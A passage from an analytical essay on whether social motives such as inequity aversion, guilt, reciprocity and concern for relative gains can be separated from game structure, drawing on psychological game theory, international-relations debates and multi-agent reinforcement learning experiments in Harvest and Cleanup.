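So far, every social motive has entered the analysis as new numbers in the same table. A prosocial weight converts the material payoffs in a cell into an effective payoff for that cell. In *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory*, Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2020) count altruism and inequity aversion among the motives that standard game theory can handle in this way. With other motives, an agent values the same outcome differently on different occasions, so no single number fits in the cell. Describing the outcomes or states in more detail can usually restore the table. This may require only a few extra variables, but at the other extreme, nobody can write down the resulting payoff table before solving the game.

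### Offers judged by their alternatives

In Weibull's small ultimatum game, the proposer offers either half of the money or 10% of it, and the responder can reject the 10%. Suppose there are 100 dollars and the responder is inequity-averse, losing a units of utility for each dollar by which the proposer gets more. Accepting the low offer gives the responder a utility of 10 − 80a and rejecting it gives 0, so the responder rejects if a is above 1/8, regardless of what else the proposer could have offered.

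Weibull cites an experiment by Falk and colleagues with a similar game, in which the rejection rate depended on what else the proposer could have offered. The evidence suggests that more responders would accept 10 out of 100 if the alternative had been to offer nothing rather than half. In both cases, accepting gives the responder 10 and the proposer 90, and rejecting gives both nothing, so no function of the final amounts can make the same responder accept in one case and reject in the other.

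Weibull solves this by defining preferences over whole plays of the game instead of amounts of money. Accepting 10% from someone who could have offered half is then a different outcome from accepting 10% from someone whose only alternative was to offer less. The two outcomes can have different payoffs, so each version of the game again has an ordinary payoff table.

If players' preferences depend on forgone options, analysts can no longer study parts of a game separately. Backward induction normally solves the last decision first, replaces it with its result and works backward. In an ultimatum game, the responder's decision taken alone is a choice between getting 10 dollars while someone else gets 90, and both getting nothing. Weibull guesses that most people would take the 10 dollars, although many reject the same split in the full game. Backward induction still works if the analyst first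 establishes the responder's preferences in the full game and keeps them fixed, but those preferences may not carry over to a game with different forgone options.

To make a learning agent judge others in this way, a designer would have to add the others' forgone options to the state. That is easy when there are two possible offers, but in Harvest it would require some account of what another agent could have done over hundreds of steps.

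### Payoffs that depend on beliefs

Battigalli and Dufwenberg give the example of a taxi passenger who feels guilty about giving the driver less than the driver expects. The passenger has M dollars and tips t, the driver expects τ, and θ measures the passenger's sensitivity to guilt. The passenger's utility is

$$(M - t) - \theta\,\max(\tau - t,\,0)$$

If θ is greater than 1, the guilt from withholding each dollar below τ outweighs the dollar saved, so the passenger tips exactly what the driver expects. With M = 20 and θ = 2, leaving no tip is worth 20 to the passenger if the driver expects nothing and 10 if the driver expects 5 dollars. The passenger keeps the same amount of money in both cases, but the payoff depends on what the driver expects, so a table with one payoff per tip has no correct entry for "no tip".

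Games whose payoffs depend on players' beliefs are called psychological games. In an ordinary game, a player's utility function assigns a number to each combination of actions. *Expectation vs. Reality* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition in which the function assigns a number to each combination of actions and beliefs. The beliefs can include what a player thinks others will do, what the player thinks others believe, and so on. In a psychological Nash equilibrium, everyone's beliefs match what the players actually do, and nobody can gain by changing strategy while those beliefs stay fixed.

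The economist Matthew Rabin used a model of reciprocity to show that a game between reciprocating players can have equilibria that no ordinary payoff table allows. Two people each choose between opera and boxing. If both choose opera, player 1 gets 1 and player 2 gets ½. If both choose boxing, these payoffs are reversed, and if they choose different events, both get 0. When both expect to meet at the boxing, player 1 strictly prefers boxing to opera. But there can also be a hostile equilibrium in which player 1 goes to the opera and player 2 goes to the boxing. Each believes that the other is deliberately spoiling the evening, and gives up ½ to deny the other 1. Player 1 now strictly prefers opera to boxing. Payoffs that depend only on actions can't produce both preferences, because player 2 chooses boxing in both equilibria.

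Kwiatkowska and colleagues work through a game in which the contradiction is even easier to see, because only one player has a real decision. Player 1 submits a proposal, which goes to player 2 or player 3 with equal probability. Player 3 always prefers to reject it. Player 2 gets 1 for rejecting it, and for accepting it gets 6 times the probability of acceptance that player 2 thinks player 1 expects. If player 2 accepts with probability p, the overall chance of acceptance is p/2. In equilibrium everyone knows this, so accepting is worth 3p and rejecting is worth 1. There are three equilibria:

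- p = 0, where player 1 expects nothing and player 2 has no reason to accept.
- p = 1/3, where accepting and rejecting are equally good.
- p = 1, where player 1 is hopeful and player 2 doesn't want to disappoint.

With fixed payoffs, player 2 would either have one best action or be indifferent between both, in which case every value of p would be an equilibrium. There could not be exactly three equilibria. The equilibrium with the best chance of acceptance is also the worst for player 1, who has the highest hopes there but is still rejected half the time.

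Enlarging the states restores the reduction here. *Bayesian Games with Intentions* (2016) shows how to rewrite a psychological game with states that encode the players' beliefs, so that utility depends on the state in the usual way. A finite number of states can be enough, even though the original utility functions cover every possible hierarchy of beliefs. *Language-based Games* (2013) describes the need to cover these infinite hierarchies of beliefs about beliefs as a drawback of the general framework.

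I think a larger cost, for the question of motive and structure, is that the entries in the table now depend on the solution.

Player 2's payoff for accepting depends on what player 1 expects, which in turn depends on what player 2 will do, so an analyst can't fill it in before knowing how the agents will play, as they could with a count of apples. The equilibrium conditions therefore contain products of probabilities, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues need non-linear programming to solve them.

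What players learn after the last move can also affect their behaviour, although it never changes predictions in a standard game. Battigalli and Dufwenberg describe people who have a favourite colour but also want others to think their taste is average. They may all wear the average colour if nobody will ever find out their real taste, but each wears their favourite if it will come out anyway. Regret also depends on what a player finds out afterwards, since *Regret in Games* (Battigalli, Dufwenberg and Lin, 2026) defines it as the gap between what the player gets and what the player believes another choice would have brought.

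### Rewards that depend on other agents' policies

The social influence reward raises the same difficulty in reinforcement learning. Jaques and colleagues train agent k on a weighted sum of its extrinsic reward and the term

$$c_k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\big[\,p(a_j \mid a_k, s_j)\;\big\|\;p(a_j \mid s_j)\,\big]$$

Here $s_j$ is what agent j observes. The first distribution gives the probability of each of j's actions, given the action k actually took. The second averages this distribution over all the actions k could have taken, weighted by how likely k was to take each one. $D_{KL}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two distributions are and is zero if they are the same.

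The reward depends on both agents' policies, not just on the state and the actions they took. Suppose k moves or stays still with equal probability, and j walks north with probability 0.9 if k moves and 0.1 if k stays still. j's average probability of walking north is then 0.5, and k receives a reward of about 0.37 for moving. If j instead walks north half the time whatever k does, k receives nothing for the same move, even when j does walk north. k also receives nothing if it always moves, because its action is then no different from its average behaviour.

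The designer can restore an ordinary reward function by adding to the state both policies and j's internal memory, which also affects j's responses. But the policies are neural networks that change throughout training, so the state would have to include every network's weights, and the transition rule would have to include the learning algorithm. If the designer instead freezes the policies and calculates the rewards, the resulting table is correct only for those policies and can't be used to explain how the agents learned them.

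The calculation can also become circular, since k's influence depends on j's response and j's influence depends on k's. Jaques and colleagues avoid this in their basic version by having the influencers act first and giving only them the influence reward. In a later version, every agent can influence the others at the next step. Each agent learns a model that predicts the others' actions and uses it to estimate its own influence, so it no longer needs access to their policies. The reward then depends on how good the agent's model is, so two agents could get different rewards for the same event.

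Agents with the influence reward earned more as a group in Harvest and Cleanup than agents without it. In one Cleanup run, the influencer moved only when going after an apple, so other agents could tell from its movement that there was an apple outside their view. This helped the group, although the formula doesn't reward helping.

### Inequity aversion with a memory

Inequity aversion is easy to write into the payoff table of a one-shot game, but in Harvest and Cleanup the agents compare running totals in which older rewards fade. Suppose each total shrinks by 10% per step before any new reward is added. An agent's neighbour eats an apple, which raises the neighbour's total from 0 to 1. If the agent ate its only apple one step ago, its own total is 0.9 and it is behind by 0.1. If it ate that apple 20 steps ago, its total is about 0.12 and it is behind by 0.88. The map can be identical in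 both cases, but the penalty is almost nine times as large in the second.

A Markov game requires rewards to depend only on the current state and actions, so a game with a penalty based on a running total for each agent is not a Markov game on the original states. Adding these totals to the state, along with the rule for updating them, makes it one. The conversion is exact because the penalty depends on the past only through the totals. An agent that can't see the totals has to estimate them from memory, which makes learning harder, but the designer can still write the full reward function before training starts.

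The repair also puts part of the agents' motive into the game's state. Two states can now differ only in how recently each agent ate, which would not matter to selfish agents on the same map. The sceptic can still say that the reward term produced a new game, but that game has new states as well as new payoffs.

### A payoff table for any prediction

Altered payoffs can represent any behaviour for a single prediction in a single game. They may seem able to do so in general if the description of a game can include forgone options, beliefs, policies and memories. Colman (2024), in *Team reasoning cannot be viewed as a payoff transformation*, proves the single-prediction result as part of a dispute over whether team reasoning, in which players ask what "we" should do, is only individual reasoning with different payoffs.

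The theorem covers any game in which at least two players each have at least two strategies. For any theory that predicts which strategy each player will choose, the material payoffs can be transformed so that players who each maximise their own payoff will make the predicted choices. The proof uses a transformation that gives every player a payoff of 1 if all of them do what the theory predicts, and 0 otherwise.

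For a prisoner's dilemma and a theory that predicts mutual cooperation, this gives the following table.

| | Column player cooperates | Column player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row player cooperates | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row player defects | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the other player cooperates, cooperating gives a payoff of 1 and defecting gives 0. If the other defects, both choices give 0. Cooperation is therefore weakly dominant, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, because a player who switches alone still gets 0, although Colman treats mutual cooperation as the only equilibrium of such a table. If each player instead gets 1 for making their own predicted choice, whatever the others do, the predicted choices are strictly dominant and form the only equilibrium.

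This did not depend on the original payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 or on the reasons behind the theory. A theory that people pick whichever option comes first in the alphabet also predicts mutual cooperation, since "cooperate" comes before "defect", and the same table reproduces that prediction. If people were following the alphabet, it would be false to describe the table as their motive and say that they badly want to cooperate with each other and care about nothing else.

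This doesn't contradict Rabin's example. The theorem covers only one prediction at a time, while Rabin's model has two strict equilibria in the same game that require opposite preferences. The theorem also allows a new payoff table for every game, whereas a fixed prosocial weight has to fit other games too.

That altered payoffs can represent some behaviour is no evidence that a motive produced it. If a prosocial weight fits agents' cooperative behaviour, it doesn't follow that they care about each other or that they had different payoffs. They might have cooperated out of habit or because they hadn't finished learning.

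### Measuring preferences before play

Evidence of a motive must be independent of the choices the motive is supposed to explain. For learning agents, the designer can consult the reward function. For people, a researcher can measure preferences before the game and use them to predict choices not used in the measurement. It also helps to check whether the behaviour stops in situations where the motive would give no reason for it.

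Brunner, Kauffeldt and Rau (2017), in *Does mutual knowledge of preferences lead to more equilibrium play?*, measured players' preferences before the games began, much as Weibull had suggested. At the University of Heidelberg, 164 participants ranked eight pairs of payments, each with one amount for themselves and one for someone else. They then played four two-by-two games built from these pairs, with a different anonymous opponent in each game. Everyone could see their own ranking of the four outcomes, and about half could also see their opponent's.

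With the rankings, the researchers could work out which game each pair was really playing. In one game, mutual cooperation paid €7 each, mutual defection paid €4 each, a lone defector got €8 and a lone cooperator got €3. Suppose one player prefers to cooperate with a cooperator but defect against a defector, and the other is selfish. Defection is the selfish player's dominant strategy, so the first player should defect too, but cannot know this without seeing the other's ranking.

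The researchers looked only at the 147 of 656 decisions that were like this one, in which the player had a unique equilibrium strategy that wasn't dominant. Their regression implies that participants played the equilibrium strategy about 29% of the time when they couldn't see the opponent's ranking and about 51% when they could. The difference was statistically significant overall, but in only one of the games when each was tested individually.

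Knowing the other player's preferences clearly helped, but 51% is what one would expect from a coin toss between two strategies. Participants tended to choose strategies that could lead to their favourite outcome or that ruled out their least favourite, whether or not they could see the opponent's ranking. Their stated preferences helped predict their choices, but often through simple rules like these rather than equilibrium reasoning.

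The rankings may also not have captured everything the participants wanted. About a third of them chose a strictly dominated strategy at least once, so either their rankings were not their true preferences or they didn't act on them. The rankings were only ordinal, so they don't show how much better one outcome was than another. Brunner and colleagues also assumed that preferences depended only on the payments, which the ultimatum experiments call into question. Seeing that an opponent is generous might make a player want to be generous in return. If that had happened often, participants who saw the rankings would probably have made more choices that looked dominated, but the rates were similar, at 26% and 24%. This is some reassurance, but the test is weak because preferences can change without leading to a dominated choice.

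### A guilt weight taken from human data

Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, tried to measure a motive in people and give it to learning agents. They estimated the size of a social term from human data, whereas designers usually choose it by hand or try several values. The data came from a public dataset of 40 people who chose between a safe payment and a 50/50 lottery while in a brain scanner. Participants chose for themselves alone or for themselves and a partner, and sometimes the partner chose for both. Every few trials, participants rated their happiness from 0 to 100.

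The guilt weight measures how much more a participant's happiness dropped after a bad result for the partner when the participant, rather than the partner, had made the choice. It was 1.118. Two agents then played a similar lottery game, in which the agent that chose the lottery lost 1.118 points for every point its partner's result fell below the lottery's average. For comparison, other agents trained with weights of 0, 0.5 and 1.

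| Guilt weight | Share of safe choices |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.1% |
| 0.5 | 15.0% |
| 1 | 39.8% |
| 1.118 | 45.9% |
| People choosing for themselves and a partner | 48.4% |

The agents with the estimated weight came closest to the human rate, but this is weak evidence about human guilt. The standard error of the weight was 7.39, so a conventional 95% interval runs from about −13 to 16 and includes all the other weights in the table. The estimate is also in happiness points per bad result, while the penalty is in reward points per point of shortfall, and the method doesn't convert one into the other. Each condition had only one training run, so the difference in results between weights of 1 and 1.118 could be due to chance. The weight also comes from the happiness ratings, not the brain scans, although the paper describes it as neurally calibrated.

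Gädeke, Willems and colleagues (2026), in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, describe what appears to be the experiment behind the dataset. They found that participants were less happy after a partner's bad result if the participants had made the choice themselves. The researchers call this a guilt effect, but note that they didn't ask participants which emotion they felt. More importantly, participants in the scanner chose the lottery about as often for themselves alone as for themselves and a partner, so there was no sign that concern for the partner made them more cautious.

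People may simply have disliked risk. The agents had no such dislike because they trained on the points themselves, but the guilt penalty made the lottery less attractive in much the same way as risk aversion would. If the partner's result is 15 points above or below the average with equal probability, a guilt weight of 1.118 lowers the value of choosing the lottery by about 8.4 points. A designer could get a similar rate of safe choices by penalising risk directly, without referring to the partner.

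The condition in which people chose for themselves alone could help separate these explanations. In that condition, an agent with the guilt weight has no partner to let down, so it should go back to choosing the safe payment about 10% of the time. An agent that dislikes risk should stay cautious, as the people in the scanner did.

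## Motives that are produced by the structure

Even if a motive measured before play predicts what agents do, a critic can object that the structure produced it. States may distrust one another because no authority protects them, and animals may find cooperation rewarding because ancestors that found it rewarding left more offspring. Motives would then be an effect of the rules and material payoffs rather than a rival explanation of behavior. Scholars of international relations have argued about a version of this objection since the 1980s.

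### States that compare their gains

Liberal theorists of international relations usually assume that a state wants the largest gain for itself. Realists answer that it must also watch how much its partner gains, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy and nobody will enforce the peace between them. In 1988 Joseph Grieco, a realist, put this into a formula, which Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, reports and criticises. If V is a state's own gain and W its partner's, the state's utility is

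$$U = V - k(W - V)$$

The positive coefficient k measures how sensitive the state is to gaps. A gap in the partner's favour lowers the state's utility, and a gap in its own favour raises it. The formula equals (1 + k)V − kW, which is the earlier mixture of own and other payoffs with a negative prosocial weight, α = −k.

The earlier Stag Hunt pays 4 for joint cooperation, 3 for defecting alone, 2 for joint defection and 0 for cooperating alone. When both states do the same thing there is no gap, so those payoffs stay at 4 and 2. A lone defector now gets 3 + 3k and a lone cooperator gets −3k. Once k is above 1/3, the lone defector gets more than 4 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Below 1/3, joint cooperation is still an equilibrium, but a state needs to be more confident that the other will cooperate. The required probability is 2/3 + k, which is about 87% at k = 0.2, compared with 67%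 for a state that ignores gaps.

Grieco's verbal claim was stronger than the formula. He wrote that a state will stay out of an arrangement, even one that brings it large gains, if it expects its partner to gain more. Lieshout gives the example of a deal worth 25 to one state and 60 to the other. With k = 0.7, the first state's utility is 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so it should accept. It refuses only if k is above about 0.71. Lieshout counts this mismatch against the formula, but it could equally count against the verbal claim.

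Lieshout's other, more important criticism is that neither version considers what happens if there is no deal. A state that faces certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more.

Grieco already thought that structure produced the motive, since he argued that anarchy (the absence of any authority above states) forces states to worry about relative gains. But he put that worry into the utility function, as a coefficient k that he held to be above zero even between allies. The alternative is to leave the utility function unchanged and build the danger that states face under anarchy into the game.

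### A longer game without the motive

Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, explained states' concern for relative gains by the constraints they face. Earlier work had traced the dispute over absolute and relative gains to different assumptions about what states prefer. In Powell's account, states value only their own gains. If one state could use an advantage to attack another with little loss to itself, states act as if they cared about the gap between their gains and others', but they don't if using force would bring heavy losses.

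A small two-stage game shows how this can happen. The numbers are an illustration and not Powell's own.

1. Two states play the Stag Hunt above and collect their payoffs.
2. If one state has gained more than the other, it may attack. An attack takes 80% of the gap from the weaker state's existing wealth and costs the attacker an amount c.
3. Each state wants the largest total for itself over both stages and gives no weight to what the other receives.

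The solution starts from the last stage. A lone defector ends the first stage 3 points ahead, so it would gain 2.4 by attacking. It attacks only if c is below 2.4. Both states can foresee this, so each chooses its first move based on the totals.

| Cost of force | Lone defector | Both cooperate | Lone cooperator | Both defect | First-stage game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 | Stag Hunt, needs 67% confidence |
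| 2 | 3.4 | 4 | −2.4 | 2 | Stag Hunt, needs 88% confidence |
| 1 | 4.4 | 4 | −2.4 | 2 | Prisoner's dilemma |

When force costs 1, a state will take an immediate gain of 3 instead of 4, provided that its partner gets 0. An observer who saw only the first stage would think that the state cared about being ahead, but in the longer model the choice comes from a constraint. If force cost nothing, the totals would be exactly those of Grieco's formula with k = 0.8.

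The deal worth 25 and 60 works the same way. The gap is 35, so the better-off state could later take 28. If force costs it 40, it won't attack, and the other state should accept the deal and keep 25. If force costs it 10, it will attack and leave the other state with 25 − 28 = −3, so the other state should refuse. A side payment of 17.5 would solve the problem by giving each state 42.5.

The two explanations predict different things when the cost of force changes. If it rises from 1 to 3, the states in the two-stage game can immediately cooperate again. States with a real taste for being ahead, at k = 0.8, would go on defecting because they still value a lone defection at 5.4. The same distinction applies to the "invasion bonus" in the simulated state of nature described earlier, which could represent a liking for conquest or summarise what conquered territory brings later. If it is a summary,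 the designer should recalculate it whenever the rules change, for instance when the simulated world gets a police force.

*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) compares Powell's approach with the economics of firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopolist or one of many competitors, and they attribute differences in its behaviour to the market. The essay also draws on a later article in which Powell argued that the debate had confused causes with effects. How much states care about relative gains depends on their security environment, so it needs to be explained even if one assumes that they do care.

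The essay also discusses bargaining over something of fixed size, where one state can gain only what the other loses, so all gains are relative. Grieco's k then has no effect on behaviour, just as a prosocial weight below 0.5 has none in a zero-sum game. A state's actions therefore cannot show whether it cares about the gap between its gains and the other's.

Economists have continued to build models of this type. In *Prudence versus Predation and the Gains from Trade*, Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Zylkin (2022) model two countries that divide their resources between current consumption and investment in future production and arms. Trade today affects the balance of power in a possible later conflict, which can make trade unattractive to one country. Making force easier to use worsens outcomes in the table, but not in every model. In *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, Trager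 (2024) extends a model by James Fearon and argues that under some conditions a greater advantage for the attacker leads to better outcomes.

### How far relative gains reach

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, accepted that states might seek relative gains and asked how much this would affect cooperation. Seeking relative gains does obstruct cooperation between two states, but it matters much less if the original game is not a prisoner's dilemma, and less still if there are more than two states.

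The number of states affects how much each can care about relative gains and still cooperate. Suppose a state gives weight k to the difference between its own gain and the average gain of all other states, and plays the Stag Hunt with one partner while the rest gain nothing. Without bystanders, joint cooperation is an equilibrium only for k up to 1/3. One bystander raises the limit to 1, because joint cooperation then puts both partners ahead of the bystander, and a second raises it to 3. With three or more there is no limit, because cooperating gains a state so much relative to the bystanders that it never benefits from holding its partner back.

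Grieco replied to both critics in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal, 1993). He objected that Snidal's assumptions avoid the realist argument. The same objection applies to the averaging in the calculation above, because a lead over distant countries does not reassure a state that fears one particular neighbour, and the limit for that state is still 1/3. Snidal responded with a further proof that the effect of relative gains shrinks as the number of states grows, even without the assumptions Grieco disputed.

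Grieco found Powell's model constructive but thought it left out other sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He may well be right. For example, a state that has gained more could use its advantage in later negotiations without ever attacking. But a longer model could include this as one more constraint. Grieco's objection would count against Powell's general approach only if some concern about relative gains remained after the model included every later use of an advantage, since that remaining concern would be a motive in the ordinary sense.

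### Selecting the reward function

Powell's states never acquire a motive, but evolving agents can, because a reward that makes its carriers successful spreads through the population. *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior* (Wang, Hughes and colleagues, 2019) tried this with learning agents in Harvest and Cleanup, evolving a social reward term instead of choosing one.

Each agent trained on its extrinsic reward plus an intrinsic reward calculated by a very small neural network, the reward network. Its inputs were running totals of each of the five players' rewards, with older rewards fading by 2.5% per step. Another version used the rewards each player expected to receive, but it was less stable and usually did worse. The agents learned within episodes while their reward networks stayed fixed. On a slower timescale, the more successful members of a population of 50 replaced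 the less successful ones, with small random changes to the networks. Success was measured as apples collected minus fines, excluding the intrinsic reward.

The researchers varied who met whom and whose returns determined success.

| Arrangement | How reward networks were selected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No reward network, random partners | Not applicable | About 0 in Cleanup and 400 in Harvest |
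| Own network, random partners | On the agent's own return | No better in Cleanup, moderately better in Harvest |
| No reward network, similar partners | Not applicable | Same as with random partners |
| Own network, similar partners | On the agent's own return | Very high returns in both games |
| One network shared by all five players, random partners | On the group's total return | About as high as with similar partners |

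To give agents similar partners, the system ranked them by how cooperative they had recently been and grouped neighbours in the ranking. It measured cooperativeness by time spent cleaning in Cleanup and by how far an agent's return fell below the group's average in Harvest.

In the earlier game, where an agent can pick 1 apple for itself or do work that brings the other agent 5, whether caring about others survives depends on how agents are matched. Suppose some agents care enough about their partners to work, while the rest are selfish. If 90% of the population works and partners meet at random, a worker gets 4.5 apples on average and a selfish agent gets 5.5. Selfish agents get 1 more at any other mixture too, so caring dies out. Now suppose the apples and possible actions stay the same, but each agent meets its own type with probability r and a random partner otherwise. Workers get more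 on average if 5r is greater than 1, so caring spreads once r exceeds 0.2.

The successful networks also differed between the two games. In Cleanup, one of the network's two internal units had almost no effect on the reward, and Wang and colleagues think agents only needed to find other agents' rewards rewarding. In Harvest, both units had large effects in opposite directions, perhaps because agents also had to respond when others were taking too much. This interpretation is tentative, but we would expect such a difference if the structure of a task shapes which motives succeed in it.

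The designers still had to make decisions when they used selection. The shared network worked because they gave all five players the same reward and scored the network on the group's return, so an agent with a more selfish reward could never join a group and exploit it. A sceptic could reasonably say that this is the same as adding up the players' rewards, but one level higher, in how networks are selected.

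### Genes that change the game

Selection can alter payoffs as well as preferences. Akçay and Roughgarden asked whether a population playing a prisoner's dilemma would keep playing it if mutants could change the payoffs. In their model, animals pursue goals over the short term, while genes spread or disappear over the long term. They found that mutants that give their partners an incentive to cooperate can invade. The resulting game resembles hawk–dove, the biologists' name for Chicken. For a large class of mutants and symmetric games, the population settles into a stable mixture of genetic types that play different games.

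With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for example, a mutant that hands over 1.5 whenever its partner cooperates can invade. The mutant does best to defect. An ordinary partner then gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates, and the mutant earns 5 − 1.5 = 3.5. Ordinary players earn only 1 against each other, so the mutant spreads.

When two such mutants meet, a lone defector gets 3.5 and a lone cooperator gets 1.5, while mutual cooperation and mutual defection still give each player 3 and 1, respectively. These are the effective payoffs of two agents with a prosocial weight of 0.3, but neither mutant cares about the other, and the 1.5 is a real transfer to the partner. Selection has therefore produced a new material game out of selfish behaviour. The critic's objection can be reversed here, because the animals change each other's payoffs and so create the structure in which their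 descendants live.

### When cooperating becomes rewarding

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the rewards depended on what everyone earned. Dridi and Akçay (2018), in *Learning to Cooperate*, allowed cooperating itself to be rewarding. In their model, pairs of animals play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers an animal's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. Each animal inherits four numbers that determine how good each of the four outcomes of a round feels. It learns by trial and error from these feelings, but its number of offspring depends on its material payoffs.

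Two learners can settle on an outcome only if both find it rewarding. Dridi and Akçay first compared four types of animal on this basis:

- Realistic animals feel good when their material payoff is positive and bad when it is negative.
- Other-regarding animals feel good whenever their partner gains, which means whenever they themselves cooperate.
- Selfish animals feel good whenever they defect.
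- Manipulators feel good whenever their partner cooperates.

Realistic animals can invade a selfish population because they learn to defect against selfish partners, so they lose nothing in the long run, and they sometimes learn to cooperate with each other. A population of other-regarding animals is easier to invade, since any of the other three types can do it. Other-regarding animals can survive in a mixture only alongside realistic ones, and only if realistic animals cooperate with them more often than with each other. This condition is hard to meet because a realistic animal also enjoys exploiting a partner that keeps cooperating.

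All four numbers then evolved freely in simulations with 150 rounds per pair. Most of the successful cooperative types found mutual cooperation rewarding and cooperating alone unpleasant. Cooperation became more common as the benefit rose relative to the cost. Selfish types still made up about 15–20% of the simulated time at every ratio of benefit to cost, and they were the most common type when the ratio was high.

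Results were much the same with 50 rounds, but with 10 rounds selfish types were the most common at every ratio. Conditional cooperators then had too little time to learn to defect against a selfish partner, whereas selfish animals had only one thing to learn.

Averaged over the simulations, the animals evolved to feel best about mutual defection, then about defecting alone, then about mutual cooperation. This ranking differs from that of the material payoffs, in which defecting alone comes first and mutual cooperation second, even though selection on those payoffs produced the feelings. A biologist who inferred the animals' preferences from the material payoffs alone would have got them wrong.

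Dridi and Akçay also summarise earlier theory about when such differences can last. If players can observe each other's preferences before they act, concern for others may be stable, because partners can treat a caring player differently. If they meet once, anonymously and at random, selection leads to preferences that match fitness exactly. Repeated meetings help this concern last because behaviour gradually reveals what a partner wants. The owners who each did better by building a selfish agent were in the situation unfavourable to such concern, since neither agent could respond to what the other had been built to want.

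### Policies that act on motives

Motives can change without selection, since the same person may be generous in one setting and competitive in another. Bosworth, Singer and Snower (2016), in *Cooperation, motivation and social balance*, model this with a self-interested motive, which aims at one's own payoff, and a caring motive, which aims at the joint payoff. They distinguish cooperative settings, such as teamwork, where one person's contribution makes the other's more productive, from competitive settings, such as a contest for promotion, where it makes the other's less productive.

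The model has three types of people. Selfish people always act on the self-interested motive and caring people on the caring one. Responsive people act on the caring motive in cooperative settings and the self-interested one in competitive settings, but switching lowers their payoff. Caring people do relatively well when cooperative settings are common, and selfish people when competitive settings are, so the mix of types slowly follows the mix of settings.

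A policy can therefore work through incentives, the motives that a setting brings out, and eventually the kinds of people there are. These effects can conflict. Bosworth and colleagues cite a study in which volunteers collected fewer donations when they received small payments. They also cite a study with the opposite result, in which sanctions protected a shared resource even though they should have been too small to do so.

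A fine for defecting can undermine cooperation if it also lowers the players' prosocial weight. Two players with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a prosocial weight of 0.45 cooperate without a fine, because they need a weight of only 0.4. A fine of 0.5 lowers the required weight to 1/3. But if the fine also makes them think of defection as something they can pay for, and their weight drops to 0.3, each does better to defect against a cooperator. An economist who treated the weight as fixed would predict that the fine could only help.

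Weibull's division of a game into rules, material payoffs and preferences still applies when structure produces motives, but changing one part may change another. This is a serious problem for experiments that change the rules and attribute the whole effect to structure. To separate the effects, a researcher would have to measure preferences again after the change.

### The same question at a slower pace

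In Powell's case, the objection succeeds against one motive, the concern for relative gains. The states had no such concern, so there was nothing to distinguish from the structure. But the objection doesn't succeed against motives in general, so motives and structure can still be told apart. The argument relies on the states' wish for gains of their own and holds that wish fixed.

The evolved rewards are different because they stay with the agents when the structure changes. Suppose caring agents have evolved in the apple game with r = 0.5, and someone then starts pairing them at random. They will still work for each other the next day, while a selfish population under the same new rule will keep picking its own apples. The two populations face identical rules and material payoffs, so only their motives explain why one pair gets 5 apples each and the other gets 1. The motives are a cause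 of this difference even though an earlier structure produced them.

Over many generations the difference disappears, because caring becomes rarer whenever partners are matched at random. The question of motive or structure then comes up again in evolution, where the players are reward functions and their payoff is reproductive success. The pairing rule is part of the game form, and scoring a reward network on the group's return changes the payoffs. Wang and colleagues changed only the pairing rule when they paired similar agents, since each agent's success still depended on its own apples. When they used a shared reward network, they changed both the payoffs and the pairing rule, because they also controlled which rewards could meet.

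The distinction is least useful where motives adjust as fast as behaviour. If responsive people could switch motives without penalty, describing them as having two motives would give the same predictions as describing them as following a single rule that takes the setting into account. Because switching carries a penalty, their motives have some inertia, which an experimenter can detect by changing the setting and watching how long the old behaviour lasts.

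Improving what agents value can keep the peace immediately. But if selfish agents do better in the surrounding structure, and less successful agents copy them or are replaced by them, the improvement fades over time unless someone maintains a rule about which agents meet or whose success counts.

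## How much concern for others a game requires

For fixed material payoffs, we can calculate how much concern for one another would make agents' cooperation stable, without deciding whether the added term belongs to the agents or to their environment. The α thresholds derived earlier give the answer for two players with two actions each. Two published measures extend the idea to larger games, but they use different standards for stability and can rank the same two games in opposite orders.

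### The selfishness level

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, add a share λ of the group's total payoff to each player's own payoff $p_i$:

$$r_i = p_i + \lambda \sum_{j} p_j$$

A social optimum is an outcome with the highest possible total. The selfishness level is the smallest λ at which some social optimum is a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises. If no λ is large enough, the level is infinite.

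In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, the total is 6 if both players cooperate and 5 if one defects. The defector gains 2 and lowers the total by 1, so λ has to be at least 2 to cancel the gain. With payoffs 4, 3, 2 and 0, the defector gains 1 and lowers the total from 6 to 4, so λ has to be at least 0.5.

Apt and Schäfer call this ratio the appeal factor of a deviation:

$$\text{appeal factor} = \frac{\text{deviating player's gain}}{\text{fall in the group's total}}$$

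In a larger game, each optimum needs a λ equal to the highest appeal factor among the profitable deviations from it. The game's level is the lowest λ that any of its optima needs. An optimum doesn't count if a player would gain by moving from it to another optimum, because the total is the same in both and no share of it would stop that player.

A level of 2 sounds like much more concern than a prosocial weight of 0.4, but in a two-player game they are the same. The formula counts a player's own payoff 1 + λ times and the other's λ times. Dividing by the sum of these weights gives

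$$\alpha = \frac{\lambda}{1+2\lambda}$$

which is 0.4 for λ = 2 and 0.25 for λ = 0.5. These are the greed thresholds of the two games. Apt and Schäfer also convert their measure to two other scales in use, on which the first game needs 0.8 and 0.67. A reported weight therefore means little without its formula.

The level depends on the group's size and the stakes in ways that differ between games.

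| Game | Selfishness level | Examples |
|---|---|---|
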